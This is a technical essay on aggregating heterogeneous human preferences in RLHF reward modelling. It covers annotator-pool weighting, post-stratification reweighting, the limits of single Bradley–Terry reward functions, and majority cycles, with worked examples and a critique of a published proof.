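All these candidates assume that people fall into types, and there is evidence that they do not. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in total. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose among four responses, most of which the researchers had written to express opposite values or a balance between them. The researchers scored each participant between 0 and 1 on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. In every country people varied widely, but the scores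 formed a single peak near the middle. If preferences are distributed this way, any boundary between groups is arbitrary, because people just on either side of it are more like each other than like people at the far end of their own group.

The single peak is weaker evidence against sub-populations than it looks. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a participant probably saw about seven for each. If two equally sized groups chose the secular response 35% and 65% of the time, individual scores based on seven choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 around group averages only 0.30 apart, and the two groups' peaks would merge into one. The survey rules out a population made up of sharply opposed groups, but not one made up of moderately different groups.

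A mixture can also approximate continuous variation by using more groups, even if no distinct types of people exist. Suppose that people's reward gap between two responses is spread evenly from −3 to 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their probabilities of choosing y₁ range from 0.05 to 0.95, and a single group would give them all 0.5. With six groups, each covering one unit of the gap, the probabilities within a group differ by at most 0.23, and more groups would reduce this further. The number of groups needed rises steeply when people differ in several unrelated ways. With three such tastes and six bands for each, there are 216 groups, and PRISM would supply about 126 comparisons per group.

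Imai and colleagues avoid groups altogether by making the mixture continuous. Their method adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It multiplies the reward gap by a strength β that follows a smooth distribution, and averages the resulting probabilities:

p*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = E[σ(β(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))], with β > 0.

This model needs only two parameters to describe the distribution. But because β is always positive, everyone tends to prefer the same response, and people differ only in how strongly they prefer it. The model therefore can't represent the annotators over 55, some of whom prefer short answers and some detailed ones. To represent them, a continuous mixture would need a distribution over the rewards themselves.

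Preferences also vary by topic. In PRISM, one model ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, while another did the reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would divide on each of 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The test is small and relies on guesses about other people, but it suggests differences between annotators matter much more for some prompts than for others.

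A single group's preferences can vary by topic, because each p_u depends on the prompt. For example, one group can want jokes in small talk and none in medical advice. But a mixture with fixed membership needs many more groups when people who agree on one topic disagree on another. If people split into two camps on each of ten topics, and the splits are independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of views, and the mixture needs a group for each. If membership can change with the prompt, as in MiCRo, two groups are enough. However, a group is then no longer a fixed set of people, so its p_u cannot be used to measure how well a trained model serves a particular person across topics.

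## What the weights measure

In the mixture, η(u) is the probability that a comparison in the dataset came from group u. Chakraborty and colleagues define it that way, then suggest thinking of it as "the relative importance of each sub-population". The weight does determine how much a group influences the aggregate, since a group with a weight of 0.8 counts four times as heavily as a group with 0.2. But "importance" also suggests that the group deserves to count for that much, and the share of comparisons it supplied can't establish this.

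### From comparisons to people to importance

Getting from η to a claim about what a group deserves takes two steps. The first goes from the group's share of the comparisons to its population share, ω(u), the fraction of the people to be represented who belong to it. The two shares are equal if developers recruit from each group in proportion to its size and the members of every group supply the same number of comparisons on average. Whether they do is an empirical question. The second step goes from population share to importance and needs a moral premise, such as that everyone's preferences should count equally. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that premise when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, and write that developers may then want that group's preferences to be "weighted more heavily". A group with ω = 0.05 might then deserve a weight of 0.3 on some prompts, a figure that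 could not be derived from a census or a dataset.

The population share also depends on whom one wants to represent. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect and treat the annotators as a smaller group standing in for them. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match the users of generative AI in each country when they collected Community Alignment. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI, has a similar target. It argues that because AI use rises with education and falls with age, weighting a sample of users to match all adults would tilt it towards the demographic profile of non-users and add bias. That seems right for a study of users, but a developer who also wants to represent non-users has to survey some of them.

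*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups people by the response they rank first and weights each group's preferences by its share of the population. The formula looks the same as the one for p*, but pooled comparisons follow it only if η equals ω.

### What determines a group's feedback weight

Suppose group u has N_u annotators, who each contribute m_u comparisons on average to the final training data. Then

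η(u) = N_u m_u / Σ N_v m_v, summing over all groups v.

Fifty annotators with 40 comparisons each have the same weight as 200 annotators with 10 each, because both groups contribute 2,000 comparisons. Recruitment determines the number of annotators, N_u. The number of comparisons per annotator, m_u, depends on how much people work, what they skip and what the developer discards.

The effect of m_u can be large. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons in HH-RLHF. Anthropic gave its high-priority tasks to about 30 regular workers, roughly half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and half from Upwork, a freelancing site. In a typical week the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, so each of them counted,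 on average, four to six times as much as an Upwork worker. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour, which gave MTurk workers a reason to finish conversations quickly. They also tended to accept more work. If the two groups had different preferences, the payment scheme would have influenced which group's preferences prevailed.

A few individuals can dominate in the same way. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into harmful replies, and about 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts. Those 50 averaged roughly 20 times as many attempts as the other workers. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

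Most published descriptions of annotator pools give the number of people in each group but not how much each group contributed. The table below gives some of these headcounts. The InstructGPT figures are from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), which reproduces OpenAI's survey, and the HH-RLHF figures are from *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' practices. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the raters in PRISM with those in DICES-990, another part of the DICES dataset. *HPSv3* (2025) reports the make-up of the annotation team for a model that scores images according to human preferences.

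| Pool | Make-up by headcount |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 52.6% Southeast Asian, 31.6% White |
| HH-RLHF | All based in the United States; 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or under; over 70% with a degree |
| PRISM | 68.5% White, 7.0% Asian |
| DICES-990 | 22.7% White, 44.5% Asian |
| HPSv3 | 56% female; 89% aged 18 to 40 |
| Community Alignment | 33% from India; 56% aged 18 to 34; 8% aged 55 or over |

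The pools differ so much that they can't all resemble the same population. For InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, outsiders can't learn more than the table shows. Annotators answered both demographic surveys anonymously, so nobody can link the answers to the comparisons and calculate η for, say, annotators over 45. Less is public about later models. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 explain that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, but the review includes no demographic figures from those reports.

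Setting demographic targets does not guarantee a representative pool. Zhang and colleagues gave their vendor target proportions for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the resulting pool was so far from these targets that they ran a second round of recruitment. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, often needed help by video call, and finished work late or not at all, which lowered both N_u and m_u. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, partly because the instructions were in English and every annotator had to know some English.

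Quality control also changes the weights. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. Because the task came with detailed instructions, a low score may have meant carelessness, but it may also have meant a different view of what is harmful. Bai and colleagues selected workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by agreement. This standard may have favoured educated people. They also dropped every comparison in which the annotator chose the weakest available strength of preference. If one group is nearly indifferent between two responses and another strongly prefers one, this rule removes mostly the first group's comparisons and raises the second group's weight on that pair.

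*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* illustrates how much such decisions can matter. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper classes the discarded answers as noise, and some of them surely were. But purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out, and the paper reports that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing those annotators therefore also took weight away from one side.

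### An example in which the weights decide the outcome

Suppose that group A prefers y₁ with probability 0.6 and group B with probability 0.2. The groups have equal numbers of members, like the two halves of Anthropic's regular workforce, but A supplies 80% of the comparisons. The training data then give

p* = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52,

and y₁ wins. With the population shares as weights, the result is

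0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40,

and y₂ wins. Nobody's preferences differ between the two calculations. The response that wins changes where A's weight is 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning can widen this difference. If the language model starts out equally likely to write either response and the penalty strength β is 0.1, an aggregate of 0.52 leads to odds of 2.2 to 1 in favour of y₁, while an aggregate of 0.40 leads to odds of 58 to 1 in favour of y₂. Kim and colleagues analyse the extreme case with no penalty, where the model always writes one response if the population split is just above one half and always writes the other if it is just below. Near an even split, a small error in the weights can therefore affect the model's output as much as a real change in what people want.

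### Reweighting the comparisons

If the developer knows which group made each comparison, there is a simple correction. Multiply the loss on every comparison from group u by ω(u)/η(u):

L(r) = −E[(ω(u)/η(u)) log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Group u appears with probability η(u) in the average over comparisons, which cancels the denominator. The effective preferences in the loss are therefore Σ ω(u) p_u.

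In the example, A's comparisons get a multiplier of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Out of 1,000 comparisons, A supplies 800 and chooses y₁ in 480 of them, and B supplies 200 and chooses y₁ in 40. The weighted count for y₁ is 480 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 400 out of 1,000, or 0.40, which is the share that equal weights should give.

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for such adjustments, explains that the aim is to give each cell of the sample the proportion it has in the population. Each cell is a combination of characteristics, such as women over 55 with a degree, so the method needs the population share of each combination, not just the separate shares of women, older people and graduates. Those joint figures are not always available.

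Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the idea on classifiers of offensive tweets. They simulated a population split equally between people quick to call a tweet offensive and people slow to do so, then trained a classifier on a pool with twice as many slow annotators as quick ones. This imbalance moved the classifier's predicted probabilities further from the true proportions, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Including each quick annotator's label twice made the probabilities about as good as those from a balanced pool. The correction hardly changed accuracy on the yes-or-no label, because a probability often shifts without crossing one half. A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the winning response could therefore miss the problem, even though step three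 uses the size of the reward gap.

The results were weaker for hate speech, which was a rare label in the data. The correction brought no clear improvement across all tweets, though it helped on those where annotators were closely divided. The simulation was also a favourable test, because a person's type was the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's type.

Developers can use the same multiplier to express importance. HH-RLHF has more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness comparisons, about 96,000 to 44,000 in the portion that Bai and colleagues used for most experiments. They tried multiplying the loss on the harmlessness comparisons and found that a factor of 2 or 3 gave the best average accuracy over the two sets. A factor of 2 raises harmlessness from 31% of the total weight to 48%. The weights end up close together because averaging the two accuracies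 gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal importance, not because of any population shares.

### What reweighting costs

Weighting some comparisons more heavily makes the estimate depend on fewer of them. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision. For n comparisons it is

n / Σ (ω(u)²/η(u)).

In the example, the sum is 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 = 1.5625, so 1,000 comparisons give the same precision as 640 split evenly between the groups. Statisticians call this sum the design effect, and its square root, 1.25, is the factor by which standard errors grow. The formula assumes that both groups' choices are equally variable. Here the heavily weighted group B is closer to unanimous, so the real loss is a little smaller, and the 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 730 split evenly.

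Balancing the groups by discarding data would be worse than weighting, because the developer would have to throw out 600 of A's comparisons and keep 400 in all. Zhang and colleagues offer balanced subsets of Community Alignment, which contain 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators and match targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education. Copying comparisons, as Eckman and colleagues did, loses as much information as weighting them. Their twelve labels per tweet, three of them copies, carry about as much information as eight separate ones.

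Weighting shrinks the effective sample sharply when a group is nearly absent from the data. If a group makes up 20% of the population but supplies 1% of the comparisons, each of its comparisons gets a weight of 20, and the effective sample falls to 22% of the data. Statisticians often cap such weights, but *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) points out that a cap introduces bias by changing the target population. With a cap of 5, the effective sample recovers to 81% of the data, but the group has 6% of the total weight instead of 20%.

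### What reweighting cannot repair

The correction requires a group label on every comparison, so it can't be applied to anonymous feedback unless the groups can be inferred. The labels must be accurate, but Eckman and colleagues note that annotators sometimes misreport their characteristics. The characteristics must also be related to preferences. If age is unrelated to how people choose, weighting by age reduces precision without correcting anything.

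Reweighting also requires every group to be present in the data. When η(u) is zero, the multiplier ω(u)/η(u) is undefined, and reweighting cannot recover preferences that nobody recorded. Community Alignment includes comparisons in Hindi and Portuguese, but every annotator needed some English, so η(u) is zero for people who speak none.

Even when a group is present in the data, the members who took part may represent it poorly. People over 55 who managed to use the annotation software are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. Giving them more weight increases the older group's influence without making its p_u more accurate. Reweighting also doesn't change how much each annotator counts relative to others in the same group. If one annotator had made all 200 of group B's comparisons, the correction would give that person half of the total weight. A developer can prevent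 this by also dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator made, but this reduces precision further.

The correction also does not alter what the annotators saw. Ouyang and colleagues stress that their contractors' choices depended on the instructions, on being paid, and on who was paying. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and the prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Even a perfectly balanced pool, hired on the same terms, would have judged the same prompts under the same instructions.

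### Weights that change from pair to pair

Chakraborty and colleagues describe η as the probability that a group gives feedback "for pair z", although their symbol η(u) does not mention the pair. Written in full, the aggregate is

p*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ η(u | x, y₁, y₂) p_u(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x).

In practice, the weights vary. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip prompts that were very unclear or outside their expertise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a website that let the researchers send different comparisons to different people. Bai and colleagues gave high-priority tasks to their regular workers and had a larger, changing group mainly try to provoke harmful replies, so the mix of people who defined "harmful" differed from the mix who defined "helpful".

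HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so for any single prompt one group has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. The reward model still blends the groups, because it generalises across similar prompts. The blend therefore depends on who supplied the comparisons across a whole topic. Community Alignment, unusually, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which lets researchers compare groups on the same responses.

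A correction based on overall shares can miss this variation. Suppose A supplies 90% of the comparisons about programming and 10% of those about medicine, B supplies the rest, and the two topics are equally common. Each group's overall share is then η = 0.5. If ω is also 0.5, every multiplier is 1 and the correction does nothing, yet A still decides almost alone what a good programming answer is. To correct this, the developer would need separate multipliers for each topic, ω(u)/η(u | topic). The developer may want uneven weights, though, if A consists of programmers or if a topic affects one group far more than others.

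Weights that depend on the pair can make a population's pooled preferences inconsistent even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two groups might label pairs of three responses, A, B and C, without noise. Group 1 ranks them A, B, C and labels only the pairs A–B and B–C. Group 2 ranks them C, B, A and labels only A–C. In the pooled labels, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

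| Pair | Labelled by | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Group 1 | A |
| B–C | Group 1 | B |
| A–C | Group 2 | C |

In the pooled data, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, though no individual annotator's preferences form such a cycle.

With fixed weights, a preference cycle needs at least three deterministic groups. If there are only two and one has more than half of the weight, its ranking wins on every pair. If their weights are equal, a response wins only where both groups agree, and those wins all fit either group's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of a cycle with 23 voters, in which 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A.

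The size of the majorities can help distinguish the two causes. With fixed weights and people who each have a reward function, the three probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2. In the 23-voter example they add up to 40/23, about 1.74, and in the table they add up to 3. The sum can exceed 2 even when both groups compare every pair. If group 1 makes 90% of the comparisons on A–B and B–C, and group 2 makes 90% of those on A–C, each majority is 90% and the sum is 2.7. A sum that exceeds 2 by more than sampling error could explain therefore means that the weights vary between pairs or that some individuals are inconsistent. A smaller sum is compatible with either cause.

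In the 90% version, a developer who knows the groups can reweight each pair separately. With ω = 0.5 for both groups, all three pairs become ties, which is the right answer for two equal groups with opposite rankings. This reduces the effective sample on each pair to 36% of its comparisons. Reweighting can't help in the version where each pair has only one group's labels, because the other group's labels are missing. The developer has to prevent this when assigning the pairs, by choosing at random who labels each one.

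## The target set by the training loss, and whether one reward function can reach it

The training loss doesn't include the groups or their weights, but minimising it on pooled comparisons still trains the reward model towards p* for each pair of responses. A reward model can always match p* on a single pair, though when people disagree it usually can't do so on every pair at once.

### The prediction with the lowest loss

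Take one prompt and one pair of responses, and let q be the probability that the reward model gives to y₁ winning. A comparison from group u costs, on average,

−[p_u ln q + (1 − p_u) ln(1 − q)].

A share η(u) of the comparisons comes from group u, so the average loss over the whole pool is the sum of these costs weighted by η(u). The model does not know who is answering, which means that q is the same in every term and the logarithms factor out of the sum. This leaves

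−[p* ln q + (1 − p*) ln(1 − q)], where p* = Σ η(u) p_u.

The derivative of the loss with respect to q is (q − p*)/(q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p* and positive when q is above, so the loss has one minimum, at q = p*. In the earlier example, group A has weight 0.8 and prefers y₁ with probability 0.9, and group B has weight 0.2 and prefers it with probability 0.1, so the best prediction is 0.74.

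The choice of loss makes the average the target. Squared error between q and the recorded choice (1 for y₁, 0 for y₂) would give the same target. Expected absolute error, however, is smallest at q = 1 whenever p* is above one half, so the reward model would learn the majority's answer as if it were unanimous.

### The cost of not knowing the group

Even at the minimum, the prediction of 0.74 describes neither group. The following identity separates the part of this mismatch that training can reduce from the part it can't:

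Σ η(u) KL(p_u ‖ q) = [H(p*) − Σ η(u) H(p_u)] + KL(p* ‖ q).

H is the entropy, and the left-hand side is the average extra loss from predicting each group with q instead of its own p_u. The proof computes the average loss in two ways. The loss is Σ η(u)[H(p_u) + KL(p_u ‖ q)] when computed group by group, and H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ q) when computed for the whole pool. Equating the two and moving the groups' entropies to the other side gives the identity.

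Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on q, so bringing the model as close as possible to the groups on average means bringing it as close as possible to p*. The bracketed term has the same value whatever the model predicts.

In the example, the pooled entropy H(p*), computed with natural logarithms, is 0.573 nats. Someone who knew which group had supplied each comparison would predict y₁ with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and their average loss would be only 0.325 nats. The difference, about 0.25 nats, is the mutual information between the group label and the answer, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero when both groups choose y₁ at the same rate. If all of A chose y₁ and all of B chose y₂, it would be 0.50 nats, equal to the entire pooled loss.

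Every model without the label incurs this loss, even a mixture model that has recovered both groups perfectly. To predict an anonymous comparison, the mixture model has to weight the groups' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, by their shares, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.74, the same prediction as the other models.

In *MiCRo*, Shen and colleagues argue that a single Bradley–Terry model has an "irreducible error" when preferences come from a mixture, and they prove a lower bound on the loss that grows with the variance of the groups' reward gaps. But when there are only two responses, one reward function can match p* exactly, so any remaining error is due to the missing group label, and adding a second reward function would not remove it. *MiCRo* can reduce that error because its second stage chooses between reward functions using information about what the user wants, which partly substitutes for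 the label.

### Two errors in a published proof

Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same minimiser in Lemma 3 of *MaxMin-RLHF*, but two of their steps need correcting. They correctly write the loss as the weighted average of KL(p_u ‖ q) + H(p_u). They then say the loss is smallest when the weighted sum of the divergences is zero. But each divergence is zero only when q equals that group's p_u, so the sum can be zero only if all the groups have the same preferences. In the example, q would have to be both 0.9 and 0.1, and the smallest value the sum can take is the bracket, 0.25.

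The other error is in equation 27, their version of the identity, which has −H(p*) where the line above it implies +H(p*). The example confirms the error, because at q = p* the printed formula gives −0.573 − 0.325, or about −0.90, and an average of divergences can't be negative.

The conclusion holds despite both errors. Neither entropy depends on the reward model, so the sign in front of H(p*) doesn't affect where the minimum lies, and p* is still the best prediction. The claim about the zero sum is more misleading because it implies that the fitted model matches every group, while the paper's main argument is that it doesn't.

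The lemma also relies on the unstated assumption that some reward function makes q equal to p* for all pairs. In the same appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues define the model's probabilities by the Bradley–Terry formula, which can't produce every set of aggregate preferences.

### From two responses to three

With two responses the premise holds. A reward gap of ln(p*/(1 − p*)) reproduces any aggregate strictly between 0 and 1, and for 0.74 the gap is 1.05. (A unanimous vote would need an infinite gap, which training can only approach.)

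Three responses, A, B and C, have three pairwise aggregate preferences. A reward function has only two independent gaps with which to fit them, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses equals the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. A reward function can therefore represent p* only if the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C.

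Suppose response A is accurate and polite, B is polite but inaccurate, and C is neither. Group 1 cares only about accuracy and group 2 only about politeness. The groups are the same size, and each group's reward gap between two responses is 4 if they differ in the quality it cares about and 0 otherwise.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward gap | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Group 2's reward gap | 0 | 4 | 4 |
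| Group 1's preference | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| Group 2's preference | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Aggregate preference p* | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| Log-odds of p* | 1.05 | 1.05 | 4.00 |
| Best fit with one reward function | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.934 |

The first two log-odds add up to 2.10, but the third is 4. Half of the population is indifferent between A and B, which pulls the aggregate preference probability for that pair towards one half, and the same happens with B and C. Nobody is indifferent between A and C, so nothing weakens that preference. No single reward function can reproduce all three log-odds, although each group has a reward function that fits its own preferences.

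The last row assumes that annotators compare the three pairs equally often. By symmetry, the best reward function puts the same gap g between A and B as between B and C. At the minimum of the loss, A's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its actual win rates, so σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.741 + 0.982, which gives g ≈ 1.32. The fit overstates the preferences for A over B and for B over C, and it understates the preference for A over C, which everybody shares. The true odds of A beating C are 55 to 1, and the fitted odds are 14 to 1.

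The misfit raises the training loss only slightly, by 0.013 nats per comparison. Not knowing the group adds 0.12 nats on average over the three pairs, about nine times as much. A developer who watched only the loss would probably not notice the misfit.

The fit also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If nobody compared A with C, the reward model could match the other two aggregates exactly at 0.741 and would then predict 0.891 for A over C, with no comparisons to test that prediction. The misfit affects the loss only when the comparisons form a closed loop, so it can't be detected for any one prompt in a dataset with a single pair per prompt.

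### How general the problem is

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A have the same product as the probabilities for the reverse loop or, equivalently, the log-odds add up. The two products differ in their counterexample, which mixes two equal groups that give three responses rewards of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4).

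These groups rank the responses in the same order and differ only in how much they like the third one. The two products are still unequal, at 0.0478 and 0.0491, so no single reward function represents the population exactly. But the log-odds around the loop differ from zero by only 0.026 in total, compared with 1.90 in the example of accuracy and politeness, and the best single reward function loses only about four millionths of a nat per comparison. The proposition establishes whether an exact fit is always possible, but not how close the best fit is.

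A single reward function fits better when the reward gaps are small, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. If the gaps in the table were 0.4 instead of 4, the log-odds would be 0.198, 0.198 and 0.400, and the first two would sum to 0.396, almost equal to the third. Shirali and colleagues express this as an approximation in which one reward function is enough to the extent that averaging the groups' probabilities gives the same result as averaging their reward gaps and then applying σ. The approximation is poor when some people feel strongly about a difference that others ignore.

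The number of conditions grows with the number of responses. With ten responses, nine reward gaps have to fit 45 aggregate preferences, so one reward function can represent those preferences only if they satisfy 36 separate equations. A mixture of different groups satisfies all 36 only in special cases.

Some of those special cases involve a great deal of disagreement, so a perfect fit does not show that annotators agree. If two equal groups have exactly opposite rewards, p* is one half on every pair, and a flat reward function, which gives all responses the same reward, reproduces it perfectly. Another case is a population in which each person has a fixed ranking drawn from the Plackett–Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight. A person's favourite is drawn with probabilities proportional to the weights, their second choice is drawn from the remaining responses by the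 same rule, and so on. Shirali and colleagues use the fact that these rankings produce pairwise preferences that are exactly Bradley–Terry.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model, but the language model it trains still implies one reward for each response, and these rewards are under the same constraint.

### Majority cycles

In the examples so far, one reward function gets the sizes of the preferences wrong but their direction right. A harder case has three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two groups out of three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each aggregate preference is therefore 2/3, with log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69. The three log-odds add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they must add up to zero.

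If the pairs are equally common, the best reward function is flat, giving every response the same reward. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third with the other, so it wins half overall, which matches the win rate that equal rewards predict. Because the loss is convex in the rewards, no other reward function can do better. The flat function's average loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per comparison, while a model that predicted p* exactly would average 0.637.

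A flat reward has no effect in the reinforcement learning step, and the language model keeps whatever tendencies it had after supervised fine-tuning. The same would happen if none of the annotators had any preference at all. Here every annotator has a definite ranking and every pair has a two-to-one majority, but the fitted rewards contain no trace of either. (With unequal weights the rewards are usually no longer flat, and their order follows the responses' Borda counts.)

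Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use this example to show where even a weaker requirement than representability fails. They require only that the response a majority prefers has the higher reward, by any amount. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. One therefore exists for the accuracy and politeness example but not for the three rankings. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

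Replacing the logistic function with another curve doesn't help with cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve, both assume a form of transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Even without a cycle, the Thurstone–Mosteller model is hardly better. From the two aggregates of 0.741 in the table, it would predict 0.902 for A over C, but the true value is 0.982.

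### How common cycles are

When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. Real populations are not drawn this way, so the figure mainly shows that cycles can occur without finely tuned shares.

Liu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a panel of at least three annotators whose rankings come from the process of successive draws described above, with weights that stay within fixed bounds. As the number of responses grows, the probability that the panel's majorities contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

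The theorem is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because it guarantees only at least one cycle among all the responses. If three annotators rank at random, a given triple has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so we would expect about seven to form cycles and the other 113 to have a consistent order.

The theorem is also about cycles in the panel's preferences. The population from which the panel is drawn has no cycles, because its pairwise preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry, as in the special case above, so one reward function represents them perfectly. The panel's cycles come from chance in who is selected. If the weights differ, these cycles become rare for any fixed set of responses as the panel grows. Lasting disagreement between large groups, as in the example of the three rankings, would produce cycles that more annotators could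 not remove, but the theorem doesn't show that such disagreement is common.

### The detail available to the reward model

A reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of features and computes the reward from those, so two responses with the same features get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the average of KL(p* ‖ q) over all pairs therefore splits into two parts. One is the loss from merging responses that people would distinguish. The other is the loss from preferences that no reward function can fit among the responses that remain distinct.

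Using finer features reduces the first part, but Dong and colleagues prove that it also raises a lower bound on the second, because more distinctions expose more cycles. They measured both parts on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of features grew, the first part fell, the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They take this as evidence that richer representations can make a reward model fit worse.

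However, if the finer features contain all the information in the coarser ones, as the paper's theory assumes, using finer features can't worsen the best achievable fit, because a reward function can ignore the extra detail. In the paper's example of a cycle with majorities of 2/3, the loss of 0.057 nats belongs entirely to the first part when the features merge two of the three responses, and entirely to the second when they separate all three. The flat reward function is best in both cases, and the total is the same. A minimum at an intermediate level of detail must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or too little data.

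### What a mixture of rankings can produce

A mixture can produce preferences that no single reward function can, but if its weights are fixed, the earlier limit still applies, and the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to at most 2. They also add up to at least 1, because every ranking agrees with at least one of the three statements. The cycle with majorities of 2/3 reaches the upper limit exactly, so the three majorities in a cycle can't all be larger than 2/3 when the weights are fixed.

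For three responses, these two limits are the only ones. The three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube whose eight corners are the eight ways to settle the three pairs without noise. Six of these corners are rankings and two are cycles. The planes where the sum is 1 and 2 each pass through three rankings and cut off one cycle. The remaining solid has the six rankings as its corners, so every point in it is a weighted average of rankings.

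The solid fills two thirds of the cube. The representable preferences form a curved surface inside it, so a mixture rarely lies on that surface. Points with a majority cycle take up one sixteenth of the solid.

Noise within groups doesn't change these limits. In a random utility model, the value of each option varies randomly and people choose the option with the highest value. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that, for every such model, some mixture of rankings gives the same pairwise probabilities. A Bradley–Terry group is a random utility model, so the pairwise probabilities from any mixture of these groups also match those from some mixture of rankings.

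With more responses, the set of possible preferences is much harder to describe. It is still a solid whose corners are the rankings, but ten responses have 3,628,800 rankings. The limits on triples still apply, but they are not sufficient for six or more responses, so data that respect the limits on every triple don't prove that a mixture with fixed weights produced them. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone could find a manageable list of conditions for any number of responses, because a closely related optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Kim and colleagues, whose method depends on the set of possible preferences, use a simpler approximation for the same reason.

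### Models that compare responses directly

A pairwise preference model can avoid this problem because it doesn't give each response a separate score. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and returns the probability that the first response is preferred. Its predictions for A against B and B against C don't determine its prediction for A against C, so a flexible enough model can match p* on every pair. Liu and colleagues describe how Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, uses such a model.

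*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a vector instead of a number, which keeps much of the convenience of a score. To compare two responses, the model groups the coordinates of one vector into pairs, rotates each pair by a quarter turn, and takes the dot product with the other vector. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the result, as it must for log-odds. The paper proves that vectors with 2k coordinates can reproduce any table of comparisons among k responses that has this sign property, including cyclic ones.

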